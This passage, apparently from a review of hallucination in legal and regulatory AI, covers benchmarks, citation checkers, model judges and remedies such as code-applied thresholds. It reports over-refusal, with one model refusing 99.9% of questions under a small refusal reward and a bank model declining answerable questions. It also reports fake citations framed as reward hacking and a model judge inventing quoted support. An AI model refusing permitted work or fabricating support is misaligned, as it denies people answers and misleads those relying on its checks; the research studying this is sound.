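| False | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |

A refusal also counts as incomplete. Scoring only correctness would have missed the misleading citations in true answers, while scoring only groundedness would have passed an answer that accurately repeats a bad source.

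Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on about 33%, nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI or Thomson Reuters' other product, Ask Practical Law AI. However, Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4.

In one error, Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules stating that deadlines are jurisdictional, which would mean a court could not excuse a late filing. The Supreme Court had held that deadlines under a related provision are not jurisdictional. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) repeats another example from the study, in which Lexis+ AI presented a rule as current law and cited the case that had overruled it. Checking only that the case exists and is on topic would not catch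 this error.

These figures describe products as they were in 2024. LLRX notes that the study predates LexisNexis' Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. LexisNexis renamed Lexis+ AI to *Lexis+ with Protégé* in February 2026.

### Newer tests of these tools

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the features that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing laws across all fifty US states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with an answer key that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had compiled over six months. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, compared with 50% for answering yes every time.

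Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions in the key, but half of its yes answers were wrong, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions and 31% of its yes answers were wrong. When asked whether Alaska may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI answered yes and cited provisions on recovering food stamps and on child support, neither of which gives the state that power.

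These results aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because the questions are about one field of law and the score covers the yes-or-no answers rather than the citations. Westlaw also limited each question to 300 characters, so the researchers had to leave out most of the context they gave the other tools.

STARA, a research tool that members of the same group had developed, scored highest, with 83%, or 92% after the researchers corrected the answer key. They found that 135 of its 181 apparent false positives were real provisions that the Department of Labor's lawyers had missed. They rechecked only STARA's errors in full, so the 92% isn't comparable with the other tools' scores. But in a partial check of Westlaw AI, only 5 of 47 apparent false positives were correct, so correcting the key would probably not raise its score much.

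STARA also reported that Michigan sets weekly benefits at 67% of a worker's average after-tax wage. The figure is in the state's current code, but it applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. A reader checking the answer against the code would find the figure but could miss the date limit.

According to LawNext (2025), the testing company Vals AI found that both legal and general-purpose AI systems answered legal research questions at least as accurately as lawyers did. This result and the poor scores on state surveys can both be true, because the tasks and products differ and lawyers make mistakes too.

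*Commit or Abstain?* mentions court filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. A federal court reviewed the filings in October 2026. This one case does not establish how often the tool is wrong.

### Scoring legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz want tests to score every condition of legal warrant, including whether the source applies to the case and is current. They propose seven labels for whether the source supports the claim. The third column applies each label to the claim that a hive must stand 3 metres from any boundary.

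| Label | Meaning | What the source might be |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | It states the rule, and the conditions are met | Section 4 requires 3 metres |
| Inferential support | The rule follows through a definition, cross-reference or exception | Section 4 refers to Schedule 2, which gives 3 metres |
| Partial support | It supports a narrower claim | Section 4 requires 3 metres beside schools |
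| Contradiction | It refutes the claim | Section 4 requires 5 metres |
| No address | It is on the topic but silent on the point | Section 4 regulates only the number of hives |
| Out of scope | It does not govern this place, date or situation | The next town's by-law |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none resolves the point | Courts disagree on whether "reasonable" means 3 metres |

Direct and inferential support count in full. Partial support counts only if the answer narrows its claim to match the source, for example by saying that the 3-metre figure applies beside schools.

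The scheme separately scores how the system responds, using six acts: answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, abstain, and correct a false premise. A good response may combine several, so graders compare the acts in the reply with the set that experts expected. For a resident who asks how many days they have to move a hive when the by-law sets no deadline, the experts might expect a correction and a warning. A reply that warns the resident to act quickly but doesn't correct the premise has one of the two expected acts. Its F1 score, which balances missing acts against unwanted ones, is

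2 × 1 / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.67

If the same reply also states a 14-day deadline as settled law, a veto reduces its score to zero. Taranukhin and Shwartz apply this veto to high-risk questions, and their examples of vetoed claims include unsupported deadlines, eligibility rules and immigration consequences. Their examples don't include distances, so anyone designing a test on by-laws would have to decide whether an invented distance of 3 metres should also trigger the veto. A refusal gets only limited credit when a narrower answer has support, so refusing everything isn't a safe strategy.

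A further score weights each error by the harm it could do:

weighted error = weights of the faulty claims / weights of all claims

Suppose a tester gives weights of 1 to "section 4 governs the distance", 2 to "3 metres" and 3 to "14 days". The invented answer then has an error of 5/6, compared with 2/3 if all claims counted equally. These weights are made up. Taranukhin and Shwartz would have legal reviewers set the weights in advance and report how much the results depend on them.

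### What the pilot and the older benchmarks measure

To try out the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each, without running a model. One answer states a default rule, one refuses to answer, and one states only what the law supports. The 18 answers contain 42 pairs of a claim and an authority.

One question, which gives no location, is how many days a tenant has to file a claim when the landlord will not repair the heating. The default answer, "You generally have 30 days", is an invented threshold. The source cited for it exists and is on topic, but does not support the 30-day figure.

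All 18 answers pass for existence and relevance, but the paper's appendix labels only seven as responding adequately. None of the six refusals does. One of the seven is a default answer, that a person who lost to a private company has 30 days to appeal, which is right on those facts. The pilot shows that graders can separate the labels on examples built for that purpose, but it can't measure how often real systems fail, because the authors chose both the questions and the faults.

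Two earlier benchmarks measure parts of legal warrant. LegalHalBench has 1,988 questions on Chinese law and scores whether the cited statutes exist and are relevant, and whether the legal claims are true. CitaLaw covers questions from laypeople and practitioners and checks whether each citation supports the sentence it is attached to. It also compares the parts of the legal argument, such as the circumstances, the illegal act and the decision.

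| What a test could check | LegalHalBench | CitaLaw | Legal warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Yes, for named statutes | Yes, for retrieved laws and cases | Yes, including quotations and exact locations |
| The claim has support | As truth of the claim | Sentence by sentence | Seven labels |
| Place and date | Only as far as the dataset covers them | Only as far as the dataset covers them | Recorded for every question |
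| Binding force of the source | Limited | Distinguishes laws from precedents | Recorded for every source |
| Choice of response | Partly, as helpfulness | Partly, as style and correctness | Six acts and a veto |

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that both benchmarks could fail to catch the incorrect 30-day deadline for an appeal against a federal agency. The cited rule is relevant, which satisfies one of LegalHalBench's scores, and it states 30 days, which may satisfy CitaLaw's sentence check. The argument is weaker for LegalHalBench, because its score for true claims should catch a deadline that is false for this user. Running all three methods on the same real answers would show how much the warrant scores add, and Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their case is weaker if the results rarely differ.

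The other objection is the amount of expert time needed. They estimate 125 to 250 hours for 250 questions, but LegalHalBench already took more than 200 hours of professional review. To save time, they would have a model suggest labels and an expert confirm the high-risk ones.

### Can a program tell whether a citation is real?

A failed search for a cited source does not prove that the source doesn't exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a citation-checking program's verdicts matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. The program could not distinguish an invented work from a real one missing from its databases, or judge whether a real work supported the claim.

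Asking a model to check references instead can be worse. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models with web search to check 100 references, half of them invalid. The models averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. The most accurate model, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 88% of the valid ones.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a larger test at Princeton, described in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI was unlikely to have written them, and planted errors in half. They also took 300 model-written summaries of court decisions from earlier research. Five models looked for the errors, with and without tools for searching legal databases and the web.

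GPT-5 did best. With the tools, it found 82.8% of the errors, up from 63.1% without them. But only 47.6% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, so more than half of its alarms were apparently false. (The checks did turn up more than ten citation mistakes that the original human authors had made.)

The share of errors GPT-5 found varied greatly by type:

| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 with tools |
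|---|---|
| Page that does not support the claim | 18.2% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 84.0% |

The 84.0% may overstate how well the checker performs. Only 42 of the 300 model-written summaries were correct, so a checker could find the errors by rejecting every one.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result on pages to missing information. Official page numbers are often available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, which charge for access. Missing court decisions also caused false alarms. The test contained 129 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free database. Qwen3.5 flagged 65.9% of these as errors, while GPT-5, which searched elsewhere more often, flagged 24.0%.

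### Does giving the checker the right page solve this?

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, put the cited page in the prompt so that models didn't have to access the source themselves. The test used real citations from US court opinions and briefs. Verma replaced some with a different case and changed only the page number in others, then asked 14 model configurations whether each citation supported its claim. The table shows results for court opinions. The last two columns come from a stricter prompt that told models to check quotations and reject passages that were merely on the same topic.

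| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Correct citations flagged | Wrong page caught, stricter prompt | Correct citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |

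The models still missed many errors when they were given a page from the right case, so lack of access can't be the whole explanation. They would face the same difficulty checking a claim about hives and boundaries against a section on hives and footpaths.

In one example, a brief quoted a principle about reading statements in context, and the citation had been altered to point to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page contained a sentence that was not there. In about two-thirds of the missed errors Verma examined, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not. Because a model judge can make up support for a false claim, its written explanation is poor evidence that anyone has checked the source.

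An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 failed to detect that a cited page was wrong and the claim contained a quotation, the quoted words did not appear on that page 92% of the time.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a document has 100 citations and five point to the wrong page. At the rates for GPT-5.4 with the ordinary prompt, the model would flag about three of the five and 12 of the 95 correct ones. A lawyer would read about 15 passages to find three errors and would miss the other two. That still takes less time than reading all 100, but the 85 unflagged citations can't be treated as verified.

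Some of the altered pages may happen to support the claim, so the true detection rates could be somewhat higher. On a small sample, three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. The test also left out statutes and regulations, which would contain most of the thresholds a resident asks about.

### Judges and replaced documents

A passage can fully support a claim even though it is no longer in force. To check for this, developers sometimes give a model judge a record of amendments, but these records are often incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when the record doesn't show that a passage has been replaced.

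One test used internet technical standards, because their publisher keeps an exact list of which document replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, the test included an answer that cited the old document after it had been replaced. The judge saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, with any sentences that mentioned the replacement removed. An answer counted as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as the reason for faulting it.

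With a correct record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 old documents as still in force.

| Judge | Caught with no record | Caught with the incomplete record | Caught with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
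| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In most of the missed cases, the judge passed the answer without comment. Changing the record's wording from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help the judges catch the errors they had caught without the record.

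The warning helped three of the judges but also caused some errors. The test included 48 older documents that newer ones had updated but not replaced. When GPT-5.5 relied on the record, it didn't call any of these replaced. With the warning, it wrongly called eight of them replaced, the same number as with no record at all. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, rather than weighing one against the other.

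Suppose a council changes the hive distance from 3 metres to 5, and the software's list of amendments misses the change. If judges treat by-laws as they treated these standards, many would approve an answer of 3 metres even when shown both versions. This result may not apply to law, because most of the replaced standards had nearly the same title as their successors, which made them easy to match, while an amending by-law may look nothing like the original. The test also covered only whole documents, and councils often amend a single section.

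### When the scoring rule decides the winner

Even when people have written the correct answers in advance, a program has to check whether a model's reply matches them. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, scored the same replies in two ways. The test has 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. Many have a threshold as the answer, such as the number of days a stock exchange has to forward an application. Twelve models received the relevant passage with each question.

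The strict method mainly compares the reply with the reference answer as text. The other asks phi4-mini, a small model from a different family than any of the twelve, whether the reply is right. (Both methods score the yes-or-no questions by matching the first word.)

| Model | Strict matching | Rank | Model judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% | 1 | 89.7% | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 3 | about 89% | 10 |
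| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | 5 | not listed here | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 10 | 94.8% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% | 12 | 92.4% | 7 (tied) |

Only Kimi K2 had the same rank under both methods. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.273, which is not distinguishable from zero with twelve models, so a model's rank under one method was of little use for predicting its rank under the other.

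Strict matching can reject a right answer because of its wording or format. If a reply doesn't match exactly, the next step accepts it if its text overlap with the reference scores at least 0.72. By the standard formula for that measure, "within 60 days of receipt" scores 0.96 against "within 30 days of receipt", so this step would accept a deadline twice as long as the real one before the later step could compare the numbers. A test for invented thresholds should compare the number and its unit first.

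The model judge, phi4-mini, isn't a reliable substitute. In Pall's comparison, it agreed with another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 79.9% of 874 replies. Pall personally reviewed 174 of the disagreements and sided with Gemini in 56.9% and with phi4-mini in 43.1%. On a separate sample where the judges agreed, Pall accepted 89.1% of their shared verdicts.

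## What reduces invented thresholds?

One remedy is to stop asking the model to supply thresholds. A research team at New York University Abu Dhabi did this after its assistant made up several air-quality limits.

In *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems*, Messi, Pärn and colleagues (2026) describe software that uses a laboratory's sensors to answer questions about conditions there. Telling a user whether the air is acceptable requires comparing a reading with a published limit. During development, the language model made that comparison itself, and the team logged its mistakes.

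### A log of made-up limits

| What the model answered | What was true |
|---|---|
| Fine particles, at 17.2 µg/m³, are above the US EPA's daily standard | The EPA's figure is 35; the reading was above the World Health Organization's guideline of 15 |
| Organic vapours, at 0.64 ppm, are below the limit of 0.8 ppm in RESET, a building certification scheme | The reading was 1.25 ppm and the limit 0.102 ppm |
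| An air-quality score of 0 is consistent with low pollution | 0 is the worst possible score |
| RESET's limit is 0.07 ppm | The stored guidelines contain no such limit |
| A reading of 0.08 ppm exceeds a WHO guideline of 0.061 ppm; one reply later, the same reading is acceptable | Only one of the two searches had supplied the guideline |

The limit of 0.07 ppm appeared after the team told the model to cite the source of any limit it applied. The model named a real scheme and attributed an invented limit to it, so a model can invent a limit even when asked for its source. Messi and colleagues conclude that the stronger instruction increased fabrication, but a single answer isn't enough to establish an increase. The last row is a case of weak retrieval, since the verdict changed with the search results.

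Messi and colleagues present the log as their reason for redesigning the assistant, not as a controlled test. The log doesn't record how many comparisons the model got right. The assistant also runs on one small open model, a compressed version of Qwen3 30B, and a leading model might make fewer of these mistakes.

### Letting code make the comparison

The redesigned assistant splits the work between the model and ordinary code:

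1. The model classifies the question and names the measurements it needs.
2. Code fetches the readings and looks up the limits in a table that gives each limit's publisher, section, value and unit.
3. Code compares each reading with its limit.
4. The model words the answer, using the results and a numbered list of sources.
5. Code matches each citation marker to that list and removes any marker that has no match.

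For the organic vapours, code would find that 1.25 is greater than 0.102, and the model would only have to put that into a sentence. If the table has no limit in the same unit as the reading, the code reports the measurement as "unrated". If several standards cover a measurement, the code applies the strictest.

The strictest standard may not be legally binding. The laboratory is in Abu Dhabi, where the US EPA has no authority, so even the EPA's real figure of 35 would only be a benchmark. The prompt therefore tells the model to make clear which sources are regulations and which are not.

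The model can still go wrong in step 4. Step 5 removes an unmatched marker but not the sentence it was attached to, so an invented limit could remain without its citation. The prompt forbids stating limits from memory, but the log is a reason not to rely on instructions alone. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a check in which code accepts a reply only if it contains the word for the decision that the rules produced. The model should also give the decision in a separate field, which code can compare exactly, because a plain text search for "admitted" would also match "not admitted".

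When Messi and colleagues tested the finished assistant on people, the 43 who used it finished three tasks in a median of 641 seconds, compared with 947 seconds for the 42 who used an ordinary dashboard. The tasks involved finding information, so the results don't show whether the answers about limits had improved. The team lists testing code against the model on thresholds as future work.

### Tying each number to a source value

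In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes checking each number just before the user sees it. The paper's example is the Philippines' economic growth in 2024.

The database returns a record with an identifier (0328), the country, the year and the value, 5.69201612823412%. The model then writes its sentence and puts the figure in a tag with the identifier. Before the sentence appears on screen, a separate program finds record 0328 and compares its value with the model's figure under a policy the developer chose.

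| Policy | The number passes if | "5.69" in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | It equals the stored value | Fails |
| Rounded | Both round to the same figure | Passes at two decimal places |
| Alias | It matches after an approved change of scale, such as "3K" for 3,000 | Fails |
| Tolerance | It is within a set margin and the text has a word such as "about" | Fails without "about" |

A number that passes gets a verified mark. In Solatorio's demonstration, the policy required an exact match, so 5.69 got a warning instead. The number stayed on the screen, although an application could block or correct such numbers. A number without a tag appears with no mark. The display program adds the marks, so a model can't fake one by writing a tick.

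No record supports an invented "3 metres", so it could never get the mark, but the resident would still see the number and would have to notice that the mark was missing. Legal thresholds also need the exact policy. If a by-law required 3.4 metres, a policy that rounded to whole metres would verify "3 metres", and a resident who followed it would break the by-law.

A verified number can still be attached to the wrong rule. Suppose the database gives 3 metres as the distance between hives and footpaths. The model writes that hives must stand 3 metres from a boundary and tags the number with the footpath record. The false statement gets the mark because the numbers match. The same could happen with a neighbouring town's record or a repealed one. Solatorio warns that users may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer, which would make such an error more convincing. Digital signatures,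 which Solatorio suggests as an extension, can prove who issued a record but not that it applies to the case.

The method also depends on the model tagging its numbers. Solatorio says models did this reasonably often in early experiments, but gives no rates.

Most rules are in prose rather than in a database. *FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking financial answers, has a model supply an exact quotation for each number. Code then checks that the quotation is in the source and contains the number, and discards the quotation if either check fails. The system abstains when the evidence it needs is missing. This stops a model from supporting a number with a made-up quotation. However, the model also records the number's period and unit, and the code can't guarantee that these are right, which is much the same gap as in Solatorio's method.

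### Following cross-references

These checks need the right text to work from. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) studied Korean rules on publicly funded research, which are spread over several levels of text. A statute sets an obligation, a decree adds conditions, and a lower-level notice may contain the numerical threshold.

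RefWalk is a search system that uses a map of the references in 12 documents, built by searching for the standard phrases that Korean law uses for references. For example, "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" becomes a link from the statute to the decree. RefWalk runs an ordinary search, adds the articles one link away from the best results, and ranks them all against three versions of the question. The model receives the ten highest-ranked articles.

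RefWalk also requires the model to fill in a form that lists each claim under the rule it comes from. Because the rule comes first, the model has less opportunity to write a sentence and then attach a citation to it.

Ju and Lee compared RefWalk with ordinary search and reranking on a set of 231 questions that a model had expanded from 56 official ones. Qwen3.6 35B wrote the answers.

| Measure | Ordinary search | RefWalk |
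|---|---|---|
| Needed articles found | 57.9% | 63.8% |
| Questions with every needed article found | 39.0% | 45.9% |
| Citations that named a needed article | 52.3% | 68.0% |
| Needed articles that the answer cited | 50.6% | 53.6% |

The form produced most of the improvement in citations. With RefWalk's search but free-form answers, only 57.0% of the citations named a needed article. The form also made the model leave out more of the needed articles, 56.3% of which the free-form answers had cited. Ju and Lee accept this because they consider a false citation worse than a missing one. It is less clear that a false citation is worse when the missing article contains an exception, because the answer may then overgeneralise the rule.

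RefWalk found every needed article for only 6 of the 57 hardest questions, which combine conditions with references across several documents. A simple search by meaning found them all for 3. On US health privacy rules, which have a flatter structure, plain keyword search found 94% of what was needed and RefWalk found 99%. The method therefore seems most useful where rules refer to one another, as when a by-law puts its distances in a schedule.

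A correct citation also doesn't guarantee a correct claim. Only 43% of the claims in RefWalk's answers matched the reference answers, compared with 36% for ordinary search.

### Training with the passage withheld

Training a model on correct answers that its passages don't contain can teach it to guess, as Joren and colleagues found with Mistral. *Retrieval-aware fine-tuning* (RAFT) is meant to teach the model not to guess, by leaving the needed passage out of some training examples and using a target answer for those examples that states that the documents don't settle the question.

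*Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) applied RAFT to the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. Of the training examples, 70% contained the needed passage and three irrelevant ones, and the other 30% contained four irrelevant passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target answers. The training sets had only 150 to 200 examples.

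The researchers scored answers with RePASs, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines three measures:

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

Here E is how well the passages support the answer, C is how much they contradict it, and O is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer covers.

| Model | Abu Dhabi rules, before and after | Australian case law, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.668 → 0.725 | 0.642 → 0.581 |
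| Teuken 7B | 0.673 → 0.713 | 0.559 → 0.586 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.594 → 0.666 | 0.477 → 0.453 |

All three models improved on the rulebooks they had trained on, but two of them got worse on Australian case law. Qwen also reached 0.725 without any training when the prompt contained three worked examples. (Training failed to produce a usable version of two other models.)

In a control test, Qwen's RePASs score was 0.657 without any passages, compared with 0.668 with them. Its answers without passages sounded plausible but misstated obligations and cited nothing. Obligation coverage (O) fell from 0.301 to 0.169, but contradiction (C) also fell, from 0.189 to 0.081, because a vague answer contains little to contradict. Deußer and colleagues conclude that RePASs can't show whether an answer is grounded.

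The higher scores are therefore poor evidence that the models invented fewer rules. Deußer and colleagues also don't report how often the trained models abstained when the needed passage was missing, though withholding it should teach them to abstain. The evidence that they improved the search is stronger. The adapted search put the right passage in its top ten 77% of the time, compared with 68% for keyword search.

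### Which errors each measure can catch

No study has compared these measures on the same questions, so the next table is inferred from how each one works. It uses the six ways "section 4 requires 3 metres" could be wrong, and assumes that someone has checked the stored thresholds against the law.

| Error | Stored thresholds | Tagged numbers | Cross-references and claims listed by rule | Withheld passages |
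|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found nowhere | Caught, if the answer can use only stored numbers | Shown without a mark | Missed | Perhaps avoided, if the model learns to abstain |
| Neighbouring town's number | Caught, if records include the place | Missed | Missed | Perhaps avoided |
| Number from a draft | Caught, if the table excludes drafts | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Repealed number | Caught while the table is current | Missed | Perhaps caught, through a link from the amendment | Missed |
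| Misread number | Caught, if records separate boundaries from footpaths | Missed | Missed | Perhaps avoided |
| Wrong citation | Caught, because the record includes the section | Partly caught, because the record behind the mark gives section 7 | Less likely | Missed |

The "missed" entries for tagged numbers apply only if the database contains the wrong record. If it holds only this town's current rules, the neighbour's number and the repealed number match no record, so the two methods work well together. Stored thresholds do best because a person has already decided which rule applies where and from what date.

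Debate between models, repeated sampling, support checks and abstention based on a model's internal states can supplement any of these measures, but they can't provide a date or place that is missing from the evidence.

### Unnecessary refusals

A model that abstains more often usually also declines questions it could have answered. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer bank customers' questions and tried making 10% to 30% of the training examples unanswerable. They chose 22%, because above 26% the model declined too many questions it could have answered from its passages. The finished model declined 12.0% of 258 test questions, compared with 4.3% before training and 20.2% for GPT-4.1.

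Many of those refusals were probably mistakes. In a comparison of training recipes on the same questions, the model trained with the best recipe declined 13.2% of them, or about 34, and only 56% of its refusals were correct. About 15 customers would have got no answer even though the bank's documents contained one. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells banking software, and they tested the model on data from that company's customers.

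Other training methods show the same trade-off more sharply. *DeclineCraft* includes a small model, Trust-Align 3B, whose training raised its correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that the documents did answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led one model to refuse 99.9% of the time.

Code can abstain on part of a question instead of all of it. The building assistant can report one measurement as unrated and still answer about the others. A by-law assistant could give the distance for a hive and say that it has no figure for the deadline.

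### Keeping the thresholds up to date

A table of stored thresholds is reliable only while someone keeps it up to date. If a council changes the distance from 3 metres to 5 and nobody edits the table, the code will apply the old rule every time and cite a real section number for it.

The work is manageable for one building with a few air-quality measurements, but there would be far more of it for the law in general. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, cites a count of more than a million binding restrictions in US federal regulations alone, and town by-laws would add many more.

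Exceptions add to the work because the table has to record when each number applies. Ten yes-or-no conditions can produce 1,024 combinations. Simpson and colleagues have a model turn the legal text into formal rules, which a separate engine applies. They describe this as moving the uncertainty from the model's answers to the written rules, where people can inspect and test them. The engine got all 225 of their scenarios right, but that shows only that it applied its own rules consistently. It was also more accurate than each of three leading models on 949 outside test cases, which is better evidence. Somebody still has to check the formal rules against the law, and again after every amendment.

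### Rules with no number to store

If section 4 requires "a reasonable distance", the table should record that the section sets no fixed distance, so that the assistant can tell the resident this. With a blank entry, the code couldn't distinguish a by-law that sets no fixed distance from one that nobody has entered yet.

Messi and colleagues take a similar approach to a common misconception about ASHRAE 62.1, a standard that sets ventilation rates but no limit for carbon dioxide. They instruct the assistant not to claim that the standard sets such a limit, and to correct users who do.

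Somebody also has to decide which rules code can apply. Rhodes gives the example of a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. A system that sends both questions to code will approve disclosures that nobody has assessed.

Models are unreliable at judging which rules code can check. Rhodes had four models label 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and FINRA guidance, and they disagreed on 61% of them. GPT-4o labelled 41 conditions as checkable by code, while Llama 3.1 70B labelled 145. Keeping only the conditions on which all four models agreed worked well for these texts. Of the conditions they all labelled checkable, 97% were correct when judged against another model's labels. For an AI agent's operating rules, the figure was 83%, because the models tended to make the same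 mistakes.

Rhodes therefore treats agreement as a first filter, then has the system write the check and test whether the check's result changes when the relevant facts change. This method is meant for systems that constantly encounter new rules and have nobody available to sort them. A town that wants an assistant for its by-laws could instead have a clerk sort them once, and again whenever the council amends them.
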